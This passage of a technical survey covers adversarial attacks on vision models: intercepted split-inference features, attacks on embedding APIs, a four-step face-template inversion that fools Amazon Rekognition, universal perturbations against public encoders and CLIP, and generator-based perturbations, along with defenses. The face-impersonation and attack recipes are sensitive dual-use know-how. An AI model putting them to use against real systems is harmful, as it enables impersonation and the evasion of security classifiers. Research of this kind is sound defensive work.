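The attacker also needs the images that produced the features. Someone who taps a stranger's connection sees only the features, so they can't compute L_features. They need to feed their own images to the device, or to a copy that uses the same weights. If the target returns full scores, the attacker could instead use the 5,000 queries for direct attacks. Square Attack needed an average of 115 queries against the undefended CIFAR-10 network in Dashtbani and colleagues' comparison, though with a larger budget. At that rate, 5,000 queries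 would cover about 43 images. Training on features makes most sense for an attacker who plans to attack more images than that, or who can't get scores.

### Protecting features in transit

Encrypting the connection stops an outsider from reading the features, but Rossolini and colleagues describe two attackers who get around it. The first uses a side channel to extract either the features or the encryption key from the device's secure enclave. Features are much smaller than the full set of weights, so they may leak even through a channel too slow to leak all the weights. The second is a paying customer of a service that supplies both parts of the model. This customer receives the features legitimately and uses them to prepare attacks on other customers.

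The operator could also send less precise features. Rounding scores interferes with attacks such as NES because they compare almost identical images, but a surrogate doesn't depend on such small differences. If the device rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of s, no entry moves by more than s/2, which hardly matters when the surrogate is learning to match the whole pattern. The attacker can also treat any fixed compression q as part of the target, because the server has to classify from the compressed features:

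f(x) = f_c(q(f_e(x)))

The surrogate then learns to reproduce q(f_e(x)) instead. Research on reconstructing images supports this reasoning indirectly. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026), the attacker trained on features that the operator had either compressed heavily with JPEG or passed through DISCO, a defense that removes part of the features. Neither method lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The attack still outperformed earlier ones, usually by a wider margin than on the original features. This is not direct evidence about adversarial examples, and Rossolini and colleagues tested only intact features.

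Random noise looks more promising because the attacker can't learn to reproduce it. But suppose the device adds fresh noise n, with an average of zero, to every transmission. The expected feature loss becomes

E‖f_e(x) + n − g_e(x)‖² = ‖f_e(x) − g_e(x)‖² + E‖n‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the best surrogate is the same as before. The noise slows training, so the attacker needs more images or has to submit each one several times. The server has to classify each image from a single noisy reading. Noise is therefore better suited to protecting a user's private image, of which an eavesdropper also gets only one noisy reading, than to preventing someone from copying the model.

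Noise lowers the server's accuracy, which limits how much an operator can add. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) describes noise as the lightweight option, since many of the more refined defenses require access to the device's layers or retraining them. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025), the server judged whether a person in a photograph wore lipstick while an attacker used the features to infer whether they wore a hat. Under the strongest distortion, the server and the attacker often did little better than guessing. Layering noise and encryption can add overhead, make the real guarantee harder to determine, or create new weaknesses, according to *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), which covers models that are split during training.

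### When the service returns an embedding

An embedding service may return no classes or confidence scores, but the attacker can make a score out of the embeddings. Let e(x) be the embedding of the attacker's image, scaled to length 1, and let t be the embedding of whatever they want it to resemble. Their cosine similarity is e(x) · t, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It also determines the distance between them:

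‖e(x) − t‖² = 2 − 2 · e(x) · t

The attacker queries the service once for t, then searches for a small change to x that raises e(x) · t. Any score-based attack can do this, because such attacks need only a number that improves as they get closer to the goal. If the encoder is public, the attacker can compute the gradient instead. A single reply also lets the attacker calculate the image's similarity to any number of other embeddings without further queries.

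*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) used Square Attack in this way against encoders that place images and text in the same space. Such an encoder can act as a classifier by choosing the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. The attack pushed each image toward a randomly chosen label and away from the others, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and up to 100,000 queries:

| Encoder | Success | Average queries |
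|---|---|---|
| AudioCLIP | 100% | 4,112 |
| ImageBind | 98% | 18,942 |
| Amazon Titan | 30% | 20,919 |
| Amazon Titan, starting from a surrogate's example | 42% | 18,019 |

The experiment treated AudioCLIP and ImageBind as closed models, though both are open. Titan is a commercial service, and at $0.00006 per query, attacking an image cost about $1.26 on average. Starting from an example built on surrogate models reduced this to $1.08. The 12-percentage-point gain in success rate is less certain, since the Titan tests used 50 images and the gain amounts to six of them.

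Changing the label is easier than matching the embedding. The successful examples against ImageBind had an average similarity of 0.26 to the target text, and running the attack for all 100,000 queries raised it only to 0.37. With full access and the same budget, the similarity reached 0.96. The difference matters when another program uses the embedding for a more demanding task, such as generating images. An image generator given the embeddings produced a picture of the target class 38% of the time after the 100,000-query attack, compared with 64% after the full-access attack.

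An attacker can also distill an embedding service. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) studies copying commercial text-embedding models from their replies, which contain 1,024 numbers per text for Cohere's model and 3,072 for OpenAI's. That work aimed to steal the models, but a copied image encoder could serve as a surrogate in the same way as Rossolini and colleagues' surrogate.

### Matching faces from 100 scores

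Face recognition systems convert each photograph into an embedding, called a template, and accept two photographs as the same person if their templates' similarity exceeds a threshold. Commercial services typically return a confidence score for the pair but not the templates. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) used those scores to locate a stranger's template.

Suppose templates had only two entries. If a stranger's similarity to a face with template (1, 0) is 0.6 and to one with template (0, 1) is 0.8, their template must be (0.6, 0.8). Real templates have many more entries, and the attacker knows only a surrogate's version of them, but different face models arrange faces in similar ways. The attack therefore takes four steps:

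1. Choose 100 faces whose templates in the surrogate are at right angles and cover the directions in which faces vary most.
2. Submit each one for comparison with the stranger's enrolled photograph and convert the confidence scores into estimated similarities, s.
3. Solve for the template. If the rows of A are the 100 known templates, the estimate is ŷ = AᵀS⁻¹s, where S holds the target's own similarities between those 100 faces and corrects for differences between the two models.
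4. Use a network trained to turn templates into pictures to generate a face from ŷ, and submit it.

On a standard set of photographs, Amazon's Rekognition service accepted the generated face as the stranger 92.8% of the time at a threshold of 99 out of 100, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. When Kim and colleagues reran an earlier attack with the same number of queries, it succeeded 0.33% of the time. Better-chosen faces alone raised this to 46.68%, and most of the remaining gain came from a more accurate picture generator. The attack takes 100 queries per victim, excluding those used to fill in the matrix S. Filling in S takes 4,950 comparisons if the attacker compares each pair once, but the same matrix can be reused for every victim.

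The attacker creates a new face instead of slightly changing an existing one, so this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, and there is no perturbation budget. The resulting faces often look unlike the victim to a person, but some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the victim. The attack relies heavily on its surrogate. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) uses the target's similarity scores to search for a matching face and needs about 40,000 queries.

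Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, report even fewer queries for a printed-mask attack that covers part of the face. Using the embeddings that the target returned, the attack succeeded on 93% to 98% of image pairs with an average of 11 to 54 queries. However, the published algorithm takes the gradient of a loss that runs through the target model, and they don't explain how to estimate that gradient from queries. If they computed it directly, the attacker had full access to the target model and the query counts mean little. Masks built on one open model and submitted to three commercial services succeeded at most 6% of the time.

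The simplest protection against Kim and colleagues' attack is to return only "match" or "no match", although a developer or other insider may still see the raw scores. Kim and colleagues also tested face models trained to arrange templates differently from public models. One reduced the attack's success rate to 41.33% and another to 0.13%, at a threshold meant to accept one false match in a million. Both tests used the original surrogate, so an attacker who trained a new one the same way as the defended model might regain much of the lost success.

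## What if the feature extractor is public and only the classifier is hidden?

Attackers can often compute a target's features on their own machines instead of intercepting them. Training a large network is expensive, so many developers download an encoder, a network that someone else has trained to turn images into features, and train a small classifier, or head, on top of it. This practice is called transfer learning. In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) point out that tutorials from Google and Microsoft suggest specific public encoders for it. An attacker who knows which encoder a target uses can download the same one.

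### Exact gradients but no loss

The target's scores are f(x) = W · g(x) + b, where g is the public encoder and W and b are the weights of the private head. If h = g(x) denotes the features, the gradient of the loss L splits into an encoder's part and a head's part, as in split inference. The attacker can compute the encoder's part exactly without querying the target. The head's part, ∇ₕL, depends on the head's weights and the correct label, and the attacker may not even know what the classes are. As Mazzone and colleagues note, an attacker who can read only some layers can't compute the loss unless the last layer is among them. A head that recognizes five people from 4,096 features has only 20,485 weights, while the encoder may have over 100 million.

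An attacker can compute the same features as the target model if the developer uses the public encoder unchanged. But if the developer retrains the encoder, the public version is only a surrogate, and the attack becomes a transfer attack.

### Matching features or displacing them

Without a loss, the attacker needs a goal defined on the features themselves. In 2016, Sabour and colleagues proposed choosing a guide image x_g and making the input's features resemble the guide's:

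minimize ‖g(x + δ) − g(x_g)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack requires a guide image and a choice of layer, but no target label (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). When Sabour and colleagues converted the features of their perturbed images back into pictures, the results resembled the guide images.

The alternative is to push the features away from their original value:

maximize ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

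Displacement needs no guide, but the attacker can't choose the resulting class. Projected gradient descent works for both objectives, but for displacement it has to start from a random point within the budget because the gradient is zero at δ = 0.

### What a linear head does with a shift

Suppose a head chooses between two classes by the sign of w · h + b. A feature shift Δh changes this score by w · Δh. Take w = (2, −1, 0), h = (2, 1, 5) and b = 0, which gives a score of 3:

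| Shift Δh | Length of shift | Change in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 100) | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 0 | 3 |
| (−2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | −5 | −2 |

The longest shift doesn't change the score because it is at right angles to w. Only the last one changes the answer. A displacement attack can therefore move the features a long way and still fail. With 512 features, the cosine between a random direction and w is typically about 0.04, so a random shift has to be about 23 times as long as the shortest one that works. Half of all random shifts move the score the wrong way. A head with many classes is easier to attack, since the shift only has to cross one of several boundaries.

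Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a related guarantee. The label can't change from y to another class j unless the shift is longer than

(z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

where z is a class's logit and w its row of weights. Beyond that length, the outcome depends on the direction. In one test, the guarantee covered only 13.4% of images, although the classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under attack.

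An attacker who matches the features of a guide image doesn't need to know which direction in feature space changes the score. If the perturbed image's features equal the guide's plus a small error e, a linear head with weights w gives the two images scores that differ by w · e, which is at most ‖w‖ × ‖e‖. As the error shrinks, every linear head gives both images the same answer, and so does any smooth nonlinear head, because its output changes only slightly when its input does. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, the classes or even the task. The match has to be closer if the guide lies near a class boundary, though, and a small perturbation budget may not allow a close match.

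### Early attacks on transfer learning

Bolun Wang and colleagues applied feature matching to transfer learning in 2018. According to Rezaei and Liu, the attacker in Wang's work had the public encoder and one image of the target class, and knew how many of the encoder's layers the developer had copied. The attacker perturbed a source image until its features at the last copied layer resembled those of the target image.

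Rezaei and Liu wanted to get past a face recognition system without a picture of anyone it recognized. Their method relies on the classifier head being linear. If one feature is enormous and the rest are zero, the class with the largest weight on that feature gets the highest score, and the softmax gives it a confidence close to 100%. They used the feature extractor's gradients to build an image that pushed one of VGG-Face's 4,096 features toward 1,000 and the others to zero or below. If an image failed, the attacker tried another feature.

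They tested this on heads trained to recognize five people, counting an image as successful if the system identified it as one of them with over 99% confidence:

| Attack | Queries to the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images built on the public encoder | 1 | 87.82% |
| ZOO, using the target's scores | 1,036,800 | 76.12% |
| Photographs of random strangers | 1 | 12.60% |

It took 48 images on average to trigger all five identities at least once. With 20 identities it took 413, or 2,836 when some people had far more training photographs than others.

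These images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the attack had no perturbation budget and could start from a blank image. They are also easy to detect by their feature values. The largest value Rezaei and Liu saw for a real face was 47.22, and limiting the crafted features to 200 cut the success rate to 0.27%. The experiment shows that a linear head can assign high confidence to features unlike any in its training data, but it gives little evidence about small perturbations.

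### One perturbation for every downstream task

Later attacks used universal perturbations of limited size, designed to work on any classifier built on a given encoder. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) reasoned that retraining an encoder changes its early layers least, because they detect edges and textures, which matter for almost any task. They therefore looked for a perturbation that makes the first layer's outputs as large as possible, which swamps the useful features.

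They compared it with an ordinary universal perturbation, computed to change the labels of a classifier on the encoder's original task. These are the error rates for ResNet-101, with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Perturbation | Original task (ImageNet) | Average over ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal | 88.1% | 43.9% |
| First-layer | 37.4% | 67.0% |

The ordinary perturbation exploited class boundaries that the new classifiers didn't share. *Smart App Attack* (2022) found the same problem with flower classifiers built on three public models. Examples based on a public model's class boundaries succeeded less than half as often as the paper's main attack.

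Ban and Dong also optimized the perturbation on random noise images with varying brightness and contrast, to make it depend less on ImageNet. This raised the average to 72.2% for ResNet-101, and the average reached 77.8% for ResNet-50 and 95.3% for a vision transformer. These figures include images that the classifiers got wrong without any perturbation, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

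*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdvEncoder, which trains a generator network to produce the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues noticed that even a large perturbation may only move an image's features within its own class, as the linear-head argument predicts. The generator's loss therefore includes a term that makes the perturbed features less similar to the original image's and more similar to those of other images, which favors directions that separate one image from another. A second term rewards changes to fine texture, which image classifiers rely on heavily.

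The experiments covered 14 methods of training encoders, with two datasets for training the encoder, two for training the generator and four for the final task. With perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 10/255, the average success rate was about 79% for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and 74% for those trained on ImageNet. A visible patch covering 3% of the image usually had a higher success rate. The same perturbations disrupted image search, reducing retrieval accuracy on one dataset from 63–81% to 22–25%.

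In a comparison on six ImageNet encoders, AdvEncoder averaged 56%, ordinary universal perturbations 46%, and Ban and Dong's best version 42%. But the attackers had only CIFAR-10 images, and Ban and Dong designed their method for an attacker who has the encoder's training data. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that Ban and Dong's method did best overall when the attacker had all of that data, and AdvEncoder did best when the attacker had only part of it.

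### Choosing the class, and encoders that read text

A targeted attack has to move every image's features to the same place. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to do this by making a separate perturbation for each image. The generator's loss combines the perturbation's size with the distance between the perturbed image's features and those of a guide image. The attack succeeded on an image if the hidden classifier assigned it to the guide image's class.

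Replacing the generator with one fixed perturbation lowered the average success rate from almost 100% to 35%, 76% and 9% on three tasks. Images start from different points in feature space, so they need different shifts to reach the same point.

The attack's success also depended on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, the attack succeeded almost every time on six encoders with CIFAR-10 heads. With cosine distance, it succeeded every time on three of them, 11% of the time on one, and never on the other two. Cosine distance doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector h, but a linear head's output does, because doubling h doubles w · h and leaves b unchanged.

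Lei and colleagues also attacked CLIP, an encoder that places images and captions in a shared feature space and that developers reuse in vision-language models. Across nine combinations of the attacker's data and the final task, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in eight and 68% in the other. These tests used heads that classify images. Many vision-language models instead use CLIP's features for individual patches of the image, and an attack that matches CLIP's summary of the whole image may not match the patch features.

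*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) instead uses displacement, computing a universal perturbation that pushes an image's features away from both their original value and the features of its caption. The attack also replaces one word of the text. The attacker has access only to a surrogate model, so the attack depends on transferring from the surrogate to a different target model.

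### Does fine-tuning break the attack?

Developers often retrain the encoder, so the attacker's copy no longer matches. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) distinguishes linear evaluation, which adjusts only the last layer, from full fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer. LoRA and AdaptFormer are intermediate options that keep the original weights and train small additions to them.

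Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tested three of these options on vision transformers with an L∞ budget of 10/255. The error rates are averages over ten tasks and three ways of training the encoder:

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and Dong's, universal | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| NRDM, per image | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
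| Downstream Transfer Attack, per image | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Full fine-tuning weakened all three attacks, but the choice of attack made a larger difference. NRDM displaces the features of one fixed layer, while Downstream Transfer Attack looks for the layers where a perturbation changes the features' direction most. These were the first three layers of an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images (MAE), but the middle layers of one trained with a method called DINO. Early layers therefore aren't always the most vulnerable, even though they may change least during fine-tuning. This explains why Ban and Dong's first-layer attack caused a 94.7% error rate on fully fine-tuned versions of the MAE encoder but only 23.0% on those of the DINO encoder.

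The attacker doesn't need to know the task either. Downstream Transfer Attack reduced the usual accuracy score from 48.1 to 15.5 on a network that labels every pixel of a scene.

Fine-tuning provided real protection in some cases. When Zheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned the DINO encoder to read house numbers, their attack caused an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 78.0% under LoRA and 90.3% under AdaptFormer. In Lei and colleagues' targeted attacks, the average success rate stayed above 99% for five of six fine-tuned encoders. For the sixth, with CIFAR-10 as the attacker's data, the rate fell from 98.9% to 70.7%. Lei and colleagues attribute the high rates to how little the weights change during fine-tuning.

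Longer fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust to perturbed images. Ban and Dong tracked one classifier during training on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. After five passes through the data, it correctly classified 95.4% of ordinary images and 55.0% of perturbed ones. By the nineteenth, its accuracy had risen to 97.0% on ordinary images but fallen to 29.0% on perturbed ones.

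Starting from an encoder already trained on adversarial examples helps more. With one such encoder, Zheng and colleagues' attacks caused errors on fewer than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and 45% after LoRA. But fine-tuning can remove this protection. Nern and colleagues adapted an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 encoder to CIFAR-10 and attacked the finished classifiers with full access. Accuracy under attack was 42.2% when they trained only the head and 3.9% when they fine-tuned everything. With an ImageNet encoder, accuracy was instead higher after full fine-tuning (38.4%) than after training only the head (15.8%).

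Developers can also include perturbed images in the fine-tuning data, but the protection depends on which perturbations they use. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an encoder trained on labeled images. Fine-tuning on Ban and Dong's perturbations gave 97.9% accuracy against that attack but only 26.3% against Downstream Transfer Attack. Fine-tuning on Downstream Transfer Attack's perturbations instead gave 90.5% against Ban and Dong's attack and 87.8% against Downstream Transfer Attack, but accuracy on ordinary images was 90.5% rather than 97.7%.

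## How does a generator network learn universal perturbations?

Ban and Dong's attack on public encoders adjusted the pixels of a universal perturbation directly, while AdvEncoder trained a generator network to produce one. A generator is a neural network that turns random numbers or an image into a perturbation. Researchers first used generators for universal perturbations in 2017, as an alternative to a slower method that worked through the training images one by one.

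### The iterative method

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a perturbation v of zero and go through a set of images:

1. Add v to the next image. If the target's label has already changed, move on.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv that pushes the perturbed image across a class boundary.
3. Replace v with v + Δv and project it back into the budget.
4. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate, and stop once it is high enough.

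Step 2 uses DeepFool, an attack that treats the decision boundaries around an image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool needs the target model's gradients.

Suppose the images have two entries, the L∞ budget is 10, the perturbation v is (8, 2) and DeepFool returns (5, 1). The sum is (13, 3), and the projection cuts it to (10, 3). The current image may now fall short of the boundary, and the change to v may also have returned an earlier image to its original label, so the method usually needs several passes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that it might never reach the desired fooling rate and that running DeepFool separately for each image makes it slow. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) still uses the same loop, applying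 it to networks that recognize radio transmitters by their signals.

### One training step

A generator G has weights θ and turns an input z into a raw perturbation with one value per entry of the image. The attacker adjusts θ instead of the pixels, so that G's output fools the target on as many images as possible. A typical training step goes like this:

1. Draw random numbers z.
2. Run the generator to get a raw perturbation r = G(z).
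3. Scale it to the budget: δ = r · min(1, ε/‖r‖).
4. Add δ to a batch of images and clip each pixel to the valid range.
5. Run the target on the perturbed images and compute the loss.
6. Update θ to lower the loss, leaving the target's weights alone.

If the largest value in r is 25 and the L∞ budget is 10, step 3 multiplies every value by 10/25 = 0.4. An output of (25, −10, 5) becomes (10, −4, 2). Clipping the original output instead would give (10, −10, 5), which uses more of the budget but distorts the pattern.

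Step 6 requires full access to the target. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient is

∇_θL = J_Gᵀ · ∇_δL

where J_G gives the rate at which each entry of the perturbation changes with each of the generator's weights. The attacker owns the generator and can compute J_G. But ∇_δL is the target's own gradient, combined over the batch. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, say plainly that they assume white-box access because they pass the target's error back to the generator. They also assume that the attacker has the target's training data. Such an attack is semi-whitebox, since the attacker can discard the target once training ends. An attacker who never had the weights would have to estimate ∇_δL from scores or use another model's gradient.

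### Three generators

Three groups posted generators of this kind within four days of one another. Hayes and Danezis called theirs a universal adversarial network (UAN). Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues described theirs in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), and Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues described theirs in *NAG*, short for "network for adversary generation".

| | UAN | GAP | NAG |
|---|---|---|---|
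| Input | 100 random numbers | A random pattern as large as the image | 10 random numbers |
| Network | Five layers that enlarge a small grid, then three fully connected layers | U-Net or ResNet generator, which shrink the pattern and enlarge it again | One fully connected layer, then five that enlarge a small grid |
| Size limit | Scaling, plus a penalty on size | Scaling | Built into the last layer |

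UAN starts with a scaling factor of about a tenth of the maximum and raises it whenever the loss stops falling. In the example above, the factor would rise from 0.04 to at most 0.4. NAG passes each output through the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10.

GAP draws its input pattern once and keeps it fixed during training, so its generator learns a single perturbation. UAN and NAG draw new random numbers at every step and learn a whole family of perturbations. Learning a family doesn't seem to weaken the attack. When Hayes and Danezis compared fixed and changing inputs on CIFAR-10, the target model's error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

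### Losses that count images

A universal perturbation needs to make a classifier mislabel many images, but it doesn't matter how wrong the classifier is on each one. This makes ordinary cross-entropy a poor objective. Shafahi and colleagues note that it has no upper limit, so a perturbation could increase the average loss indefinitely through its effect on a single image. They therefore cap each image's loss at a fixed value.

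The generators' losses deal with this problem in different ways. Let p be the probability that the target gives the image's original class after the perturbation, and let q be the highest probability of any other class. The untargeted losses, which the generator minimizes, are:

- **UAN:** max(log p − log q, −κ) + α‖δ‖
- **GAP:** −log(−log p)
- **NAG:** −log(1 − p), plus a diversity term

The first part of UAN's loss is the margin in log-probabilities, with a floor at −κ. Hayes and Danezis set κ to 0, so an image stops contributing to this part as soon as the target model misclassifies it. GAP instead uses the logarithm of the cross-entropy.

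Differentiating each loss with respect to the original class's logit shows how strongly an image influences the generator. The last row assumes that another class is already ahead:

| p | Cross-entropy | UAN | GAP | NAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.659 | 0.341 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.659 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Plain cross-entropy would give almost no weight to images that the target still classifies confidently and much more to those that already fool it, while the other three losses do the reverse.

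For a targeted attack, UAN uses the targeted margin and GAP uses log(−log p_t), where p_t is the target class's probability. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried aiming each image at the class to which the target model assigned the lowest probability, and this worked about as well as their untargeted loss.

NAG's diversity term is there to stop the generator from producing nearly the same perturbation for every z. Mopuri and colleagues generate a batch of perturbations, one per image, then shuffle them so that every image gets a different one. The term is

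L_d = −Σ d( f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δ′ₙ) )

where δₙ is an image's first perturbation, δ′ₙ is the one it gets after shuffling, and d is the cosine distance between the target's two probability vectors. If the generator ignored z, each distance would be zero. The generator therefore lowers the loss by finding perturbations that cause different mistakes.

NAG's perturbations led VGG-F to predict a wider range of labels. 257 classes accounted for 95% of its predictions, compared with 173 for the iterative method. Mopuri and colleagues also generated perturbations at ten points between two random inputs. All ten fooled ResNet-152 on 87% to 88% of images, so the generator had learned a continuous range of working perturbations.

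Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called their own perturbations diverse because the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. Mopuri and colleagues thought these perturbations looked almost alike. Both descriptions can be right, since a fine texture looks much the same after it is shifted, even though its pixels may hardly match the original's.

### Why there is no discriminator

These generators use ideas from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which usually create realistic images. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator uses the discriminator's output as feedback to improve.

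A discriminator needs real examples to train on, and the attacker has no collection of universal perturbations. As Mopuri and colleagues explain, the attacker knows only that the desired perturbations fool the target. The target's outputs show whether a perturbation does this, so the target replaces the discriminator, with its weights frozen. Training is also simpler because only the generator changes. The perturbation budget already limits how much the images can change, so there is less need for a discriminator to check that they look natural. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminator's loss.

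### Results on ImageNet

Poursaeed and colleagues compared GAP with the iterative method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The budgets are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale:

| Budget | Target | GAP | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 10 | VGG16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| L∞ = 10 | VGG19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L∞ = 10 | Inception | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2 = 2,000 | VGG19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
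| L2 = 2,000 | ResNet152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |

The generator did better in five of the six comparisons, but two of the L∞ rows need correcting. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues originally reported 78.3% for VGG16, not 78.8%. The Inception row compares two versions of the network, because they had tested only the older one.

Poursaeed and colleagues don't explain why GAP lost by nine points on ResNet-152. The network probably isn't the reason, since UAN slightly outperformed the iterative method on ResNet-152 under the same L2 budget. UAN's results are mixed, although Hayes and Danezis say it consistently beat earlier attacks. On validation images, it beat the iterative method in all six L∞ comparisons but lost four of the six L2 comparisons. Hayes and Danezis report error rates, which aren't directly comparable with the fooling rates in the table.

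NAG's average fooling rate under the L∞ budget was 90.4% on GoogLeNet, compared with 78.9% for the iterative method, but on VGG-16 it was slightly lower, at 77.6% against 78.3%. NAG also needed a lot of training data. Its fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 61.5% with 1,000 images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000.

A targeted universal perturbation has to push images of every kind into the same class. Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators for ten randomly chosen target classes. With an L∞ budget of 10, the resulting perturbations made Inception-v3 predict the target class for 52.0% of images on average. They believed theirs were the first effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet. The perturbations contained patterns that looked like the target class.

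### Is the generator necessary?

An attacker with the target's gradients can also train the perturbation's pixels directly. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, using batches of 32 images and a standard training algorithm. Under the same L∞ budget, their perturbations fooled VGG16 on 94.3% of images and VGG19 on 95.0%, well above GAP's 83.7% and 80.1%. NAG did slightly better than their method on GoogLeNet, with 90.4% to 88.9%.

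Shafahi and colleagues used the same approach to find a perturbation 13 times faster than the iterative method did. Three training algorithms cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to between 13% and 14%, while plain gradient steps cut it only to 42.6%.

Much of the early generators' advantage may therefore have come from training on batches of images with a suitable loss, which doesn't require a generator. UAN's last layer alone uses about 154 million weights to produce an ImageNet perturbation of 150,528 numbers. In *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues count the need for a generator as a drawback. *CIVA* (2026) uses a directly trained perturbation as a baseline and adds it to every video frame that an AI agent receives. Genetic algorithms are another option, though *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers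 have rarely tried them.

A generator is more useful to an attacker who wants many perturbations, because each new one takes a single run of the network. It can also take an image as input and produce a perturbation for that image alone. This raised GAP's average success rate across the ten target classes from 52.0% to 89.1%, and each perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds.

### Shared boundaries

Both approaches rely on a correlation across images in the direction to the nearest class boundary. To measure the effect of this correlation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with random noise on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. At an L2 length of 2,000, random noise changed 10% of labels, while the universal perturbation changed about 85%.

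The shortest adversarial perturbation for an image points straight at the nearest decision boundary. Across many images, most of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A random combination of that subspace's 100 main directions changed the labels of 38% of new images.

Suppose every image is at distance 1 from a flat boundary. A perturbation v crosses the boundary if its component in that direction is at least 1. A random v of length ρ in n dimensions typically has a component of about ρ/√n in any given direction, so it needs a length of about √n, which is 388 for an image with 150,528 entries. If all the boundary directions lie in a subspace of m dimensions and the attacker draws v from that subspace, v needs a length of only about √m, or 10 when m is 100.

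In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this result but considered it only part of the explanation. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, so the result guarantees success only for fairly large perturbations. It also guarantees only that, for each image, either v or −v will work. For example, with two classes and one flat boundary, adding v pushes images of one class toward the boundary and images of the other away from it.

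Curved boundaries remove this second difficulty. Suppose the region around an image where its label stays the same lies inside a circle of radius R, and the image is at distance 1 from the circle's edge. Moving the image in either direction parallel to the nearest part of the edge takes it out of the circle after a distance of at most √(2R − 1), which is about 10 for R = 50. Next to a flat boundary, the image could move any distance parallel to the boundary without crossing it.

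Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries around most images curve this way along the same directions, and found such shared directions in deep networks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also finds that these directions are largely shared across images. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), universal perturbations lie mostly along these directions. It adds that curved boundaries aren't always easier to attack, because that depends on how far the boundary is from the image.

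### Perturbations as features

In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues studied what a classifier responds to rather than the shape of its decision boundaries. They ran the classifier on an image, on a perturbation, and on the sum of the two, then measured how closely the logits for the sum matched those for the image and those for the perturbation.

For a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the logits for the perturbed image closely matched those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the original image. The perturbation therefore determined the classifier's output, while the image acted as noise. Perturbations made for a single image, when run alone, produced logits that matched those for the perturbed image poorly, so they worked only together with their image.

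If photographs are just background, the attacker's choice of training photographs shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training targeted perturbations on three unrelated photograph collections. These perturbations worked nearly as well as those trained on ImageNet. Training on plain white images or random noise gave worse results, so the background does matter somewhat.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives more evidence that these perturbations contain recognizable features. The patches that looked most like the target class also fooled the classifier most often. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas perturbations made for one image were useless after a shift of more than eight pixels.

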